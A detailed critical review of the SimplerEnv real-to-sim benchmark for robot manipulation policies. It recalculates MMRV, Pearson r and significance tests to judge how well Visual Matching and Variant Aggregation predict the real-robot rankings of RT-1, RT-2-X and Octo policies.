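Li and colleagues tested different combinations of these steps on opening and closing drawers to find out which ones matter. Some tests replaced the photograph with a rendered room from ReplicaCAD, a collection of indoor scenes modelled by artists. The success gap in this table is the average absolute difference between simulated and real success rates.

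| Background | Drawer texture | Robot texture | MMRV | Success gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered room | Original | Original | 0.087 | 0.272 |
| Rendered room | Matched | Original | 0.087 | 0.266 |
| Rendered room | Original | Matched | 0.087 | 0.272 |
| Rendered room | Matched | Matched | 0.087 | 0.328 |
| Photograph | Original | Original | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| Photograph | Matched | Original | 0.142 | 0.253 |
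| Photograph | Matched | Matched | 0.050 | 0.136 |

Matching everything gives the best result on both measures. Matching the background and the drawer but not the robot gives an MMRV of 0.142, worse than the 0.087 with no matching. Li and colleagues suspect that policies perform worse when parts of a scene look inconsistent, such as a realistic drawer next to an arm with obviously artificial colours. They conclude that the steps help only when applied together and to the whole scene.

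The success gaps fit this explanation. Matching both textures in a rendered room gave the largest gap, and with a photographed background, matching only the drawer was worse than matching neither. But Li and colleagues didn't test a photographed background with a matched robot and an unmatched drawer, which would have helped test the explanation.

The MMRV values are much weaker evidence because they come from only three policies: RT-1 (Converged), RT-1 (15%) and RT-1-X. With so few policies, one or two rollouts can change the result. The paper's text names RT-1 (Begin) instead of RT-1 (15%), but the detailed results list RT-1 (15%) and give that checkpoint's real success rates.

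For example, the average MMRV of 0.142 for opening and closing drawers depends on a tie. In the simulation with the photograph, the matched drawer and the unmatched robot, RT-1 (Converged) and RT-1 (15%) both had a success rate of 0.444 at opening drawers, which fits 12 successes in 27 rollouts. Li and colleagues list an MMRV of 0.111 for opening, but their formula gives 0.037 for these scores, which lowers the average to about 0.105 (our calculation). That is still worse than 0.087, but one more success for RT-1 (Converged) would have put the two policies in the right order and lowered the average to 0.087.

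The best value, 0.050, is just as fragile. It depends on the order of the policies at closing drawers:

| Closing drawers | RT-1 (Converged) | RT-1 (15%) | RT-1-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.926 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Simulation, nothing matched | 0.704 | 0.556 | 0.741 |
| Simulation, everything matched | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.851 |
| Simulation, everything matched, average of four arm colours | 0.861 | 0.667 | 0.891 |

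The first three rows come from the drawer test, and the last row comes from the main results. RT-1-X is the worst of the three on the real robot, but it came first in simulation in every setting that wasn't fully matched. With everything matched, RT-1 (Converged) beat it by 24 successes to 23, and that one-success difference is why MMRV fell from 0.087 to 0.050.

The improvement in the drawer test didn't hold up in the main results. The main results average four arm colours, while each score in the drawer test is consistent with 27 rollouts, one per layout, and so probably comes from a single colour. With four colours, RT-1-X is back in first place at closing drawers. If we calculate MMRV for the same three policies from these four-colour scores, we get 0.087, the same value Li and colleagues found with no matching.

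The policies' ranking on the real robot is also uncertain. RT-1 (Converged) closed the drawer in 25 of 27 trials, RT-1 (15%) in 24 and RT-1-X in 20. By our calculation, the gap between RT-1 (15%) and RT-1-X is only about 1.4 standard errors.

The success gap is more informative because every rollout affects it, even when the policies' ranking stays the same. Without any matching, RT-1-X opened a drawer in 2 of 27 simulated rollouts. With everything matched, it succeeded in 9, compared with 14 on the real robot. Switching to a photographed background reduced the average gap from 0.272 to 0.198, and also matching both textures reduced it to 0.136. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a difference between two settings is about 0.05. The total reduction, also 0.136, is therefore probably real, but the 0.062 from the textures could be chance. Using the four-colour scores from the main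 results, we calculate a gap of 0.186, barely below the 0.198 for the photograph alone.

The drawer test gives fairly good evidence that Visual Matching brings simulated success rates closer to real ones, and the photographed background is likely a main contributor. The test gives little evidence that Visual Matching improves the ranking of these three policies. All three are versions of RT-1, so the test doesn't show how Visual Matching affects other kinds of policies, such as Octo-Base and RT-2-X, which weren't included.

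### Mass and friction matter less

Li and colleagues didn't measure the weight distribution or friction of the real objects. They gave each object a uniform density, using GPT-4 or a Google search to look up the density of its material, and estimated friction from the material too. For the empty can, they looked up the mass and divided it by the volume to get the density. Errors in these values would be a serious problem if the ranking of the policies depended on them.

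Changing the simulated mass and friction mostly had little effect on how well simulation scores predicted real results. In the can task, MMRV stayed the same across 16 combinations of can mass and gripper friction, with masses from 10 to 80 g and friction coefficients from 0.25 to 2. For the drawers, Li and colleagues tested six values of cabinet joint friction from 0.0125 to 0.20. Pearson r stayed between 0.903 and 0.941, and MMRV was 0.055 except at a friction of 0.15, where it was 0.105.

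We calculate that Octo-Base moving ahead of RT-2-X in simulation would produce that one higher value, so it probably doesn't indicate a problem with the physics. Their usual simulated scores on the drawers are 0.227 and 0.250, close enough for a few rollouts to reverse their order. Their real scores are 0.333 and 0.481, and MMRV counts that whole difference when the order is reversed.

The parameters affected success rates by up to 15%, according to Li and colleagues. A slippery gripper presumably makes grasping harder for every policy, which lowers the scores without changing the policies' ranking much. A badly tuned controller is a bigger problem because it puts the hand in the wrong place before the hand touches anything.

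These tests used all six Google Robot policies, so they are stronger evidence than the drawer test of the image. But they cover only two tasks, both fairly tolerant of error. Even at 80 g, a can is light for this arm. Li and colleagues also simplified each object's centre of mass but didn't vary it, and they didn't run any of these tests on the WidowX. Stacking one block on another could well be more sensitive to friction than picking up a can.

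The simulator's method for calculating contacts affects whether it reproduces grasps correctly. With one method, parts of the Google Robot and the object passed into each other during a grasp, so Li and colleagues had to switch to another. A rerun of two tasks in Isaac Sim suggests that the choice of simulator mattered less once they had fixed this.

### What the composite image can't show

The main weakness of the composite image is that it leaves out simulated shadows on the table. The formula takes every table pixel from the photograph, which covers the can's shadow even though the simulator may have calculated it correctly. Nor does a shadow move across the table as the arm comes down towards the can. Li and colleagues list missing shadows among the limitations of their method. A policy that uses shadows to judge the gripper's height would be at a disadvantage in simulation, though they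 didn't test whether any of the policies do this.

A related problem is that a texture taken from a photograph includes the highlights and shading in that photograph, and these stay fixed on the object's surface when the robot turns it.

The photograph also has no depth information. The simulator calculates which objects block others from view using only the objects it contains, so something that appears only in the photograph can never hide the arm, even if it is closer to the camera.

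The other main limitation is that the camera has to stay still. When a real camera moves, near objects shift more in the image than distant ones, but a photograph shows the scene from only one position. The Google Robot's camera moves with its body, so tasks in which the robot starts from several places need a separate photograph for each. Green-screening with a still photograph doesn't work for policies that rely on a wrist camera, because every frame would need a new background.

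A three-dimensional scan avoids this problem. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a simulator that represents the workspace as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which software can render from any viewpoint. Its builders scan the robot, table and background with a phone, then scan each object separately. The phone records colours differently from the robot's cameras, which supplied the policies' training images, so the builders fit a colour correction by comparing rendered images with real ones from the same viewpoint. SimplerEnv doesn't need this correction for its backgrounds because they come from videos of the real trials.

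### How much work a scene takes

Li and colleagues wanted to match the real images with only modest manual effort. They don't say how many hours a scene took, but they do describe the steps. Common objects such as cans and apples come from a public library of 3D models, and less common ones from a 3D scan or a program that reconstructs a shape from one photograph. Someone then has to scale each model to its real size, simplify its surface and create a separate shape for calculating collisions. Sometimes this shape needs correcting by hand, for example by flattening the bottom of a can so that it stands properly.

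The cabinet took the most effort. Li and colleagues measured the real one and built its drawers and joints by hand. They suggest that tools for reconstructing objects with moving parts could speed this up. They also name a goal for future work, which is to produce thousands of scenes fully automatically.

A new policy also needs checking before anyone trusts its scores. If it behaves very differently in simulation than on the real robot, the *SimplerEnv* documentation recommends feeding it frames from a real video, which rules out the simulated image as the cause. If its actions still look wrong, the code that connects the policy to the simulator may be at fault. For example, the code may pass on the parts of a command in the wrong order, which can reduce a good policy's success rate to near zero.

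## What the original paired trials showed, policy by policy

Under Visual Matching, simulation ranked most policies correctly on most tasks. The six Google Robot policies form 15 pairs on each of four task families. In 58 of these 60 pairs, the two policies had different real success rates, and simulation ordered 53 of the 58 correctly. On the WidowX, it ordered 10 of 11 such pairs correctly (we calculated both counts). Some of the mistakes depend on only one or two rollouts.

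Each cell shows the real success rate first, then the simulated one.

| Google Robot policy | Pick coke can | Move near | Open or close drawer | Open drawer, place apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.853 / 0.857 | 0.633 / 0.442 | 0.870 / 0.730 | 0.185 / 0.065 |
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.920 / 0.710 | 0.583 / 0.354 | 0.796 / 0.565 | 0.185 / 0.130 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 / 0.567 | 0.450 / 0.317 | 0.630 / 0.597 | 0.407 / 0.213 |
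| RT-2-X | 0.907 / 0.787 | 0.733 / 0.779 | 0.481 / 0.250 | 0.074 / 0.037 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 / 0.170 | 0.350 / 0.042 | 0.333 / 0.227 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 0.133 / 0.027 | 0.017 / 0.050 | 0.000 / 0.139 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| MMRV | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.055 | 0.000 |
| Pearson r | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.915 | 0.969 |

| WidowX policy | Spoon on towel | Carrot on plate | Stack blocks | Eggplant in basket |
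|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.042 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Octo-Base | 0.333 / 0.125 | 0.250 / 0.083 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.233 / 0.431 |
| Octo-Small | 0.417 / 0.472 | 0.083 / 0.097 | 0.125 / 0.042 | 0.433 / 0.569 |
| MMRV | 0.000 | 0.111 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pearson r | 0.827 | 0.575 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

For the Google Robot, Li and colleagues report an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average r of 0.924 across three columns, "Pick Coke Can", "Move Near" and "Drawer". The "Drawer" column (MMRV 0.027, r 0.942) is the average of two drawer task families, so each of those counts half as much as the can task. Weighting all four task families equally makes little difference, giving an MMRV of 0.049 and an r of 0.929 (our calculation).

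The best evidence for the simulator is that its ranking of the policies changes from task to task much as the real ranking does. RT-2-X comes first at moving objects and fourth at opening and closing drawers, both in reality and in simulation. RT-1-X comes first at placing the apple in both, although it ranks in the middle or lower half on the other real tasks. A simulator that favoured the same policies on every task couldn't reproduce this. The simulator ranks the best real policy first in three of the four task families, which a random ranking would do about one time in 60 (our calculation).

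### Octo-Base fails at moving objects in simulation

On the move near task, simulation ranks only one pair of policies in the wrong order, but that error is the most serious in the results. Octo-Base succeeded in 21 of 60 real trials, while RT-1 (Begin), which had barely started training, succeeded in only one. In simulation, Octo-Base scored 0.042 and RT-1 (Begin) scored 0.050. The task's MMRV of 0.111 comes entirely from the 0.333 difference between their real success rates.

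The two simulated scores correspond to 10 and 12 successes in 240 rollouts (our calculation, assuming one seed for Octo-Base). Three more successes for Octo-Base would have put it ahead and reduced MMRV to zero, as would any simulated score for it between 0.050 and 0.317. But simulation would still have badly underestimated Octo-Base, whose simulated score is almost nine-tenths lower than its real success rate.

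Li and colleagues found that the results for Octo-Base and RT-1 (15%) changed most between reality and simulation, which they attribute to these policies' greater sensitivity to visual differences. Octo-Base's sensitivity to the colour of the simulated arm could explain its failure here, but they tested arm colours on the can task, so it's not clear how much colour contributed to the failure on this task.

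Excluding Octo-Base would raise r on this task only from 0.855 to 0.89 (our calculation), so that policy just partly explains why r is lower here than on the other three tasks. RT-2-X scores slightly higher in simulation than in reality, while the three stronger RT-1 policies score 13 to 23 percentage points lower. RT-2-X's lead over RT-1 (Converged) therefore grows from 10 points in reality to 34 in simulation.

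### RT-1 (15%) and RT-1-X swap places on the drawers

RT-1 (15%) succeeded in 43 of 54 real drawer trials and RT-1-X in 34. This gap of 0.167 is about two standard errors, so RT-1 (15%) is probably the better policy. In simulation, RT-1-X leads by 0.032, or seven rollouts in 216, which is too little to tell them apart (our calculation). This one reversal in ranking produces the MMRV of 0.055.

When drawer opening and closing are scored separately, simulation ranks all the policies correctly on opening (MMRV 0.000, r 0.983) but puts three pairs in the wrong order on closing (MMRV 0.123, r 0.768). On closing, it ranks RT-1-X above both RT-1 (Converged) and RT-1 (15%), and Octo-Base above RT-2-X, which closed the drawer in 63% of real trials but only 34% of simulated ones. Only one of these three errors remains when the opening and closing results are averaged.

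Closing a drawer may be too easy in simulation for some policies. It only takes a push in roughly the right direction, and even RT-1 (Begin) succeeded in 28% of simulated rollouts. Its real-robot score of zero is a placeholder because operators stopped those trials early. Leaving this policy out raises r for the drawers only from 0.915 to 0.93 (our calculation).

### The two Octo policies swap places on the carrot

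On the real WidowX, Octo-Base put the carrot on the plate 6 times and Octo-Small twice, in 24 trials each. In simulation, they succeeded 6 and 7 times, in 72 rollouts each. That one-rollout difference reverses their ranking and produces the MMRV of 0.111. The real-robot difference is also uncertain, at about 1.6 standard errors (our calculation).

Li and colleagues also recorded how often each policy grasped the carrot, which helps locate the problem. Simulation reproduces the grasping rates closely: 0.500 in reality and 0.528 in simulation for Octo-Base, and 0.208 and 0.278 for Octo-Small. What differs is what happens after the grasp (our calculation):

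| Policy | Real grasps that ended on the plate | Simulated grasps that ended on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-Base | 6 of 12 | 6 of 38 |
| Octo-Small | 2 of 5 | 7 of 20 |

Once it has grasped the spoon, Octo-Base also completes the task less often in simulation (9 of 25 cases) than on the real robot (8 of 12). These numbers are small, but they suggest that simulation reproduces this policy's grasps better than its placements.

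### Scores are often too low, and unevenly so

Of the 24 simulated Google Robot scores, 18 are below the real ones, four are above and two are equal. By our calculation, the simulated scores are about 11 percentage points too low on average, but the gap varies widely: RT-1 (Converged) has no gap on the can task, RT-1 (15%) scores 21 points lower in simulation on the same task, and Octo-Base scores 31 points lower at moving objects.

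The WidowX scores don't follow this pattern. Their average error is almost zero because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. In simulation, Octo-Base scores 21 points too low with the spoon and 20 points too high with the eggplant. Both Octo policies score too high with the eggplant, so it would be wrong to assume from the Google Robot results that simulation always underestimates real performance.

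The RT-1 policy trained only on can-picking demonstrations kept its correct rank, but its success rate fell from 0.680 to 0.403, the largest drop of any policy on the can task. Li and colleagues had added it because they suspected that a policy trained on less data might be more sensitive to differences between simulation and reality. The other policies had learned from datasets with more than 80,000 demonstrations of many tasks. The large drop fits their suspicion, but one policy isn't enough to tell whether the narrow training data caused it.

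### Testing the levels with Kruskal-Wallis

To check whether simulated success rates differ from real ones by more than chance, Li and colleagues ran a Kruskal-Wallis test for each policy. The test pools a policy's real and simulated outcomes, ranks them, and checks whether one group's average rank is higher than chance would explain. Since every outcome is either a success or a failure, this amounts to comparing two success rates. If $R$ is the real rate from $n_R$ trials, $S$ the simulated rate from $n_S$ trials, $\hat p$ the success rate of all $N=n_R+n_S$ trials together, then the test statistic is

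$$H=\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{(R-S)^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_R}+\frac{1}{n_S}\right)}$$

The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if H exceeds 3.84. For RT-1 (15%) on the can task, we calculate an H of about 10.9, counting 75 trials on each side, so the difference is significant.

| Task | Real trials per policy | Policies with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pick coke can | 75 | 3 of 6 |
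| Move near | 60 | 3 of 6 |
| Open or close drawer | 54 | 2 of 6 |
| Open drawer, place apple | 27 | 0 of 6 |
| Each WidowX task | 24 or 30 | 0 of 3 |

Li and colleagues take the many non-significant results as a sign that Visual Matching is effective. But the table shows fewer significant differences where there were fewer trials, which suggests another explanation, that small samples can miss even large differences. The same pattern appears within the can task. With 25 trials for each orientation, no policy differs significantly for either lying position, and two do for the standing can. With all 75 trials together, three policies differ significantly.

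The test also seems to ignore simulation's extra rollouts, since the paper's notation has the same number of trials on both sides. By our calculation, if all 300 simulated rollouts of the can task count as separate trials, simulated and real results differ significantly for five of the six policies, all except RT-1 (Converged). But this overstates the number of independent trials, because the four arm colours repeat the same 75 layouts. On the WidowX, Octo-Base's 21-point error with the spoon is not significant, but that doesn't show that the simulated and real results agree.

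### Prediction error ranks the policies much worse

Ranking the policies by how well they predict recorded actions also works badly on tasks other than the can task. Li and colleagues measured each policy's mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and demonstrated actions, on 25 demonstrations for each robot. On the Google Robot, MSE averaged in the same way as the simulation results gives an MMRV of 0.375 and an r of 0.308, far worse than the 0.056 and 0.924 from simulation.

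However, Li and colleagues used training demonstrations for the Google Robot because the Google Robot dataset has no public validation split. A policy that had memorised those demonstrations would have a low prediction error even if it performed poorly, so this is a poor test of prediction error as people normally use it, on held-out data.

The WidowX comparison did use held-out demonstrations, and the result was even worse. Pearson r is negative on all four tasks and reaches −1.000 on the eggplant task, so policies that predicted the demonstrations better tended to do worse on the robot. All four MMRV values are consistent with the same ranking of how well the policies predicted the demonstrations, with RT-1-X first, Octo-Base second and Octo-Small third (our calculation). RT-1-X didn't complete any of the real tasks. The four results therefore come from comparing one ranking with four sets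 of real scores, and are much weaker evidence than four separate failures would be.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, give a likely reason why prediction error misleads. Most of a demonstration consists of moving through free space, where many different paths work equally well. A policy can have a high error there and still succeed, while a small error during the grasp makes it fail. When they calculated the error only over short stretches that matter for success, and aligned the predicted actions with the demonstrated ones, the rank correlation with success improved from −0.61 to −0.87 across 27 checkpoints. (A perfect measure would give −1, because a lower error should mean more success.)

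In their tests, ordinary prediction error perfectly ranked five checkpoints from different stages of one training run. But it ranked five policies trained on different amounts of data almost backwards, with higher error tending to accompany higher success (a correlation of +0.90). These tests measured success in a simulator, so they don't directly contradict Li and colleagues, whose policies differ in architecture, training data and training time all at once. Still, prediction error may be more useful for choosing between checkpoints of one model than the comparison with SimplerEnv suggests.

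### How much six and three policies can establish

The real trials limit which differences between policies anyone can use to judge the simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, puts the number of trials needed to detect a 20-point difference at 57 per policy if both policies face matching layouts. Three of the Google Robot task families have about that many. Grouping the 58 pairs by the size of the real difference gives this picture (our calculation):

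| Difference between real success rates | Pairs | Correct order in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points or more | 33 | 32 |
| 10 to under 20 points | 17 | 16 |
| Under 10 points | 8 | 5 |

So simulation is good at separating policies that clearly differ. Fifteen of the 33 pairs in the top row include RT-1 (Begin), which is weak enough to reject without a simulator, but the other 18 are all in the right order. The pairs aren't independent, since each policy appears in many of them. Four of the six policies are also versions of RT-1, so the top row is evidence about only three kinds of policy.

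Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that telling success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 apart takes about 356 independent trials per policy. *PhAIL* (2026), a real-robot benchmark, estimates that detecting a difference of 5 points takes 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts. Running that many trials is easier in simulation. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 rollouts per task for differences under 10 points, a minimum that all the simulated Google Robot scores meet and none of the real ones do.

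Li and colleagues list choosing between checkpoints among the uses of SimplerEnv, but apart from RT-1 (Begin), they tested only one pair of checkpoints from the same training run. Over all four task families, RT-1 (Converged) succeeded in 154 of 216 real trials and RT-1 (15%) in 152. With the tasks weighted in the same way, their simulated success rates are 61% and 50% (our calculation). The last 85% of training therefore raised success by 11 points in simulation, but by only about 1 point, give or take 9, on the real robot. Simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of the extra training, though there is no second pair of checkpoints to check this against.

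The WidowX results are even weaker evidence. Seven of the 10 correctly ordered pairs include RT-1-X, which never succeeded on the real robot. The other three compare Octo-Small with Octo-Base. Octo-Small scored higher on all four tasks in simulation and on three with the real robot, so a simulator that always ranked Octo-Small above Octo-Base would have ordered just as many pairs correctly. Octo-Small succeeded in 28 of its 102 real trials and Octo-Base in 21 of 102 (our calculation), so it's uncertain which is better overall even on the real robot.

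## What varied scenes add: Variant Aggregation and tests of robustness

Variant Aggregation leaves the scene looking simulated, changes its appearance several times and averages the results. Li and colleagues found that it predicted the ranking of policies on real robots less well than Visual Matching. They also used the altered scenes to study how much changes in a policy's surroundings affect its success rate.

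### How the scenes vary

Each task has a base scene in a rendered room adapted from the ReplicaCAD collection. Li and colleagues then change one thing at a time, with two variants of each:

- the background, using different rooms
- the lighting, darker or brighter
- the distractors (objects that have nothing to do with the task), fewer or more
- the table texture, a solid colour or a strong pattern

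A policy attempts every layout in every scene, and its score is the average over all attempts. The can task has nine scenes with 75 layouts each, or 675 rollouts per policy. The base scene for the move near task already contains distractors, so its only distractor variant removes them, and the scores are consistent with an average over eight scenes. The scores for both drawer task families are consistent with seven scenes, so Li and colleagues probably left out one pair of variants there (our calculation).

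SimplerEnv's variants are modelled on those in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which measured which changes in a robot's surroundings make its policy fail. One of its findings supports changing one thing at a time. On the real robot, combining a new table texture with a second change was about as hard for the policy as the new texture alone. The policy succeeded in 52.8% of trials with new table textures, 55.6% with new textures and a new background, and 50.0% with new textures and new distractors.

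The idea of averaging over varied scenes comes from domain randomization, a method for training policies in simulation. Developers vary textures and lighting at random during training so that the policy learns to ignore them, and they hope it will then treat the real world as one more variation. In real-to-sim evaluation the policy has finished training, so it can't learn to ignore anything. Averaging can only help if the errors of the individual scenes cancel. A simple way to write this for one policy on one task is

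$$S_k = R + b + e_k, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k = R + b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

where $R$ is the real success rate, $S_k$ the simulated one in scene k, $b$ the error common to all K scenes and $e_k$ the extra error in scene k. If the extra errors scatter around zero, the average removes most of them, but $b$ stays however many scenes there are. That wouldn't hurt the ranking if $b$ were the same for every policy.

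### Variant Aggregation ranks the policies less well

Each cell shows the real success rate first, then the one from Variant Aggregation.

| Google Robot policy | Pick coke can | Move near | Open or close drawer | Open drawer, place apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.853 / 0.898 | 0.633 / 0.500 | 0.870 / 0.323 | 0.185 / 0.026 |
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.920 / 0.813 | 0.583 / 0.446 | 0.796 / 0.267 | 0.185 / 0.021 |
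| RT-1-X | 0.760 / 0.490 | 0.450 / 0.323 | 0.630 / 0.294 | 0.407 / 0.101 |
| RT-2-X | 0.907 / 0.823 | 0.733 / 0.792 | 0.481 / 0.353 | 0.074 / 0.206 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 / 0.006 | 0.350 / 0.031 | 0.333 / 0.011 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 0.133 / 0.022 | 0.017 / 0.040 | 0.000 / 0.069 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| MMRV | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.321 | 0.148 |
| Pearson r | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.737 | 0.235 |

Li and colleagues report an average MMRV of 0.143 and an average r of 0.778 for Variant Aggregation, compared with 0.056 and 0.924 for Visual Matching. Of the 58 pairs of policies with different real success rates, Variant Aggregation orders 45 correctly, eight fewer than Visual Matching (our calculation). The two methods do about equally well when the task is to move objects, and both get the same one pair wrong there. Nearly all of Variant Aggregation's additional mistakes are on drawer tasks.

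For opening and closing drawers, Variant Aggregation has an MMRV of 0.321, which is closer to the random-order average of 0.51 than to zero (our calculation). RT-1 (Converged) succeeds in 87% of real trials but only 32% of simulated ones, compared with 73% under Visual Matching. The four strongest policies range from 48.1% to 87.0% on the real robot but only from 26.7% to 35.3% in simulation, and r among them is −0.53 (our calculation). A developer could tell from these scores that Octo-Base and RT-1 (Begin) are worse than the other four policies, but would learn very little about those four.

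The rendered room explains part of this. In the test of drawer images, which used a single rendered room with nothing matched, RT-1 (Converged) succeeded in 34 of 54 rollouts (63%). The comparison is rough because that room may not be one of the seven here, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from the variants. The variants also seem to hurt the policies unequally. RT-1 (Converged) falls by 31 points and RT-1-X by 11 from the single room to the average over seven, which removes most of the difference between them.

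RT-2-X loses much less, and it ranks first in both drawer task families under Variant Aggregation but fourth in each on the real robot. Its pretraining on images and text may help it cope with rooms that look artificial, though Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Octo-Base is the clearest example of an error that averaging does not remove because all the scenes share it. It picks up the can in 29.3% of real trials but 0.6% of simulated ones. In all three task families where their real-robot scores differ, Variant Aggregation ranks Octo-Base below the barely trained RT-1 (Begin). The likely cause is the simulated arm's appearance. The variants change the room but not the robot, and Li and colleagues prepared their tuned arm colours for Visual Matching. With the untuned arm, Octo-Base scored 0% on the can task even against the photographed background. If the variants also use that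 arm, adding more rooms and tables would not correct the score.

### The same scenes in Isaac Sim

SimplerEnv normally runs on the SAPIEN simulator. To check that their results didn't depend on it, Li and colleagues rebuilt two of the tasks in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and ran Variant Aggregation there with five of the six policies.

| Policy | Can: real | Can: SAPIEN | Can: Isaac Sim | Move near: real | Move near: SAPIEN | Move near: Isaac Sim |
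|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Converged) | 0.853 | 0.898 | 0.410 | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| RT-1 (15%) | 0.920 | 0.813 | 0.441 | 0.583 | 0.446 | 0.100 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.490 | 0.380 | 0.450 | 0.323 | 0.125 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.350 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 0.133 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.000 |

The policy ranking in Isaac Sim was mostly correct, with one pair in the wrong order on each task. MMRV was 0.064 for the can task and 0.053 for moving objects, and r was 0.973 and 0.865, respectively. For the same five policies, SAPIEN's MMRV was slightly worse, at 0.091 and 0.133 (our calculation).

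However, the success rates of the three stronger policies fell by 44% on average on the can task and by 70% at moving objects (our calculation). The policies, tasks and types of variation were the same, so forecasts based on the simulated scores would differ greatly between simulators.

Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of physics simulator isn't critical for tasks like these. Their test supports this for ranking policies, although the three stronger policies are only 0.06 apart on the can task in Isaac Sim and 0.05 apart at moving objects, so their order there could easily change. The test is also limited as evidence about physics, because SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both use the PhysX engine. It didn't include Visual Matching or the drawers, where Variant Aggregation works worst.

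### Measuring one change at a time

Instead of averaging over the variants, a developer can compare each one with the base scene. This shows how sensitive a policy is to a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained in and those it is tested in. Li and colleagues define the effect of a shift as

$$\Delta\text{Success}(\text{shift}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big(\text{Success}(\text{shift},k)-\text{Success}(\text{base})\big)$$

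which is the average change over the two variants. They added a fifth shift, camera pose, by pointing the simulated camera lower or higher. They ran two RT-1 policies on the can and move near tasks, one trained with image augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and altered brightness) and one without.

The real figures come from trials by Xie and colleagues on the same type of robot. The researchers covered the table or the wall behind it with patterned paper, shone coloured LED lights on the scene, swapped the distractors and tilted the robot's head. The policies had to pick up one of several objects, such as a Pepsi can, a water bottle or a bag of crisps. Each variant had 12 trials.

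In this table, the "size" columns are the published values, which don't show whether success rose or fell. We calculated the signed changes from the success rates in each variant.

| Shift | No augmentation: real size | Simulated size | Simulated signed change | With augmentation: real size | Simulated size | Simulated signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.028 | 0.048 | +0.04 | 0.167 | 0.123 | −0.03 |
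| Lighting | 0.083 | 0.057 | +0.06 | 0.042 | 0.075 | +0.04 |
| Distractors | 0.111 | 0.080 | +0.05 | 0.083 | 0.059 | +0.03 |
| Table texture | 0.389 | 0.144 | −0.10 | 0.167 | 0.189 | −0.16 |
| Camera pose | 0.458 | 0.473 | −0.47 | 0.375 | 0.394 | −0.39 |

Li and colleagues calculate r and MMRV across the five shifts for each policy separately, rather than across policies. For the policy without augmentation, r is 0.831 and MMRV is 0.000, so simulation puts the shifts in the right order. For the policy with augmentation, r is 0.970 and the published MMRV is 0.041. However, 0.041 is the largest single violation, and their formula gives 0.016 by our calculation.

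So moving the camera causes the biggest problem for both policies in simulation, as it does in the real world. Xie and colleagues attribute the size of the effect to the training data, which came from a camera at a fixed angle.

For the policy without augmentation, changing the camera pose causes a drop of 0.473 in simulation and 0.458 in reality, but this close match is partly a coincidence. The simulated figure averages a drop of 0.753 on the can task and 0.192 at moving objects, and neither is near the real figure. The can task is more like the real picking tasks, and simulation considerably exaggerates the drop there. At moving objects, the policy succeeds in only 47% of rollouts to begin with, which limits how far its success rate can fall.

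The drop measured on the real robot is also imprecise. The policy's success rate was 91.7% without any shift and 45.8% with the two new camera angles, which fit 11 successes in 12 trials and 11 in 24. The standard error of the drop is about 13 percentage points (our calculation). Every real drop for this policy uses the same baseline, so one more or one fewer success in the baseline trials would have changed all five drops by 8.3 points without affecting their order.

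Simulation and reality differ most on table texture. Changing the texture lowers the success rate of the policy without augmentation by 0.389 on the real robot. In simulation the change is only 0.144 in size, and it is smaller still when its sign is counted, because a solid-coloured table raised success at moving objects. The gap of 0.245 is about two standard errors of the real drop, so it's probably not all noise. A developer relying on simulation would have seriously underestimated the effect of a new tablecloth on this policy.

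Simulation can't be trusted to show whether a mild shift helps or hurts. New backgrounds, lighting and distractors lowered the real success rate of the policy without augmentation, but raised its simulated success rate slightly on average. Most of that rise comes from the move near task, where both new backgrounds and both new lighting conditions helped. The distractor results for that task aren't comparable, because the simulated variant removes distractors while the real trials replaced them with new ones. By our calculation, simulated and real changes still correlate overall when their signs are kept, with r at 0.87 for the policy without augmentation, and at 0.96 for the augmented policy if all its real changes were also drops.

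### What the comparison leaves open

The real-robot trials by Xie and colleagues are not paired with SimplerEnv's simulations, since the objects, tasks and variants all differ. The comparison tests whether broad types of change have similar effects in simulation and on real robots. A simulator may pass that test without resembling a particular robot's workspace. Xie and colleagues also built Factor World, a set of simulated tasks for policies trained in simulation, and again found new table textures and camera positions harder than new backgrounds, lighting and distractors. Agreement on this rough order is therefore modest evidence that SimplerEnv's scenes are accurate.

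It's also unclear from the two papers which real policy the figures describe. Li and colleagues list the same real-robot changes for the policy without augmentation that Xie and colleagues discuss in their main results, but Xie and colleagues say those results come from the policy trained with both of their types of augmentation. One of the two labels must be wrong. The labels in Li and colleagues' table may well be right, because its augmented policy loses less under new camera positions and new table textures, the shifts where Xie and colleagues found that cropping helped most.

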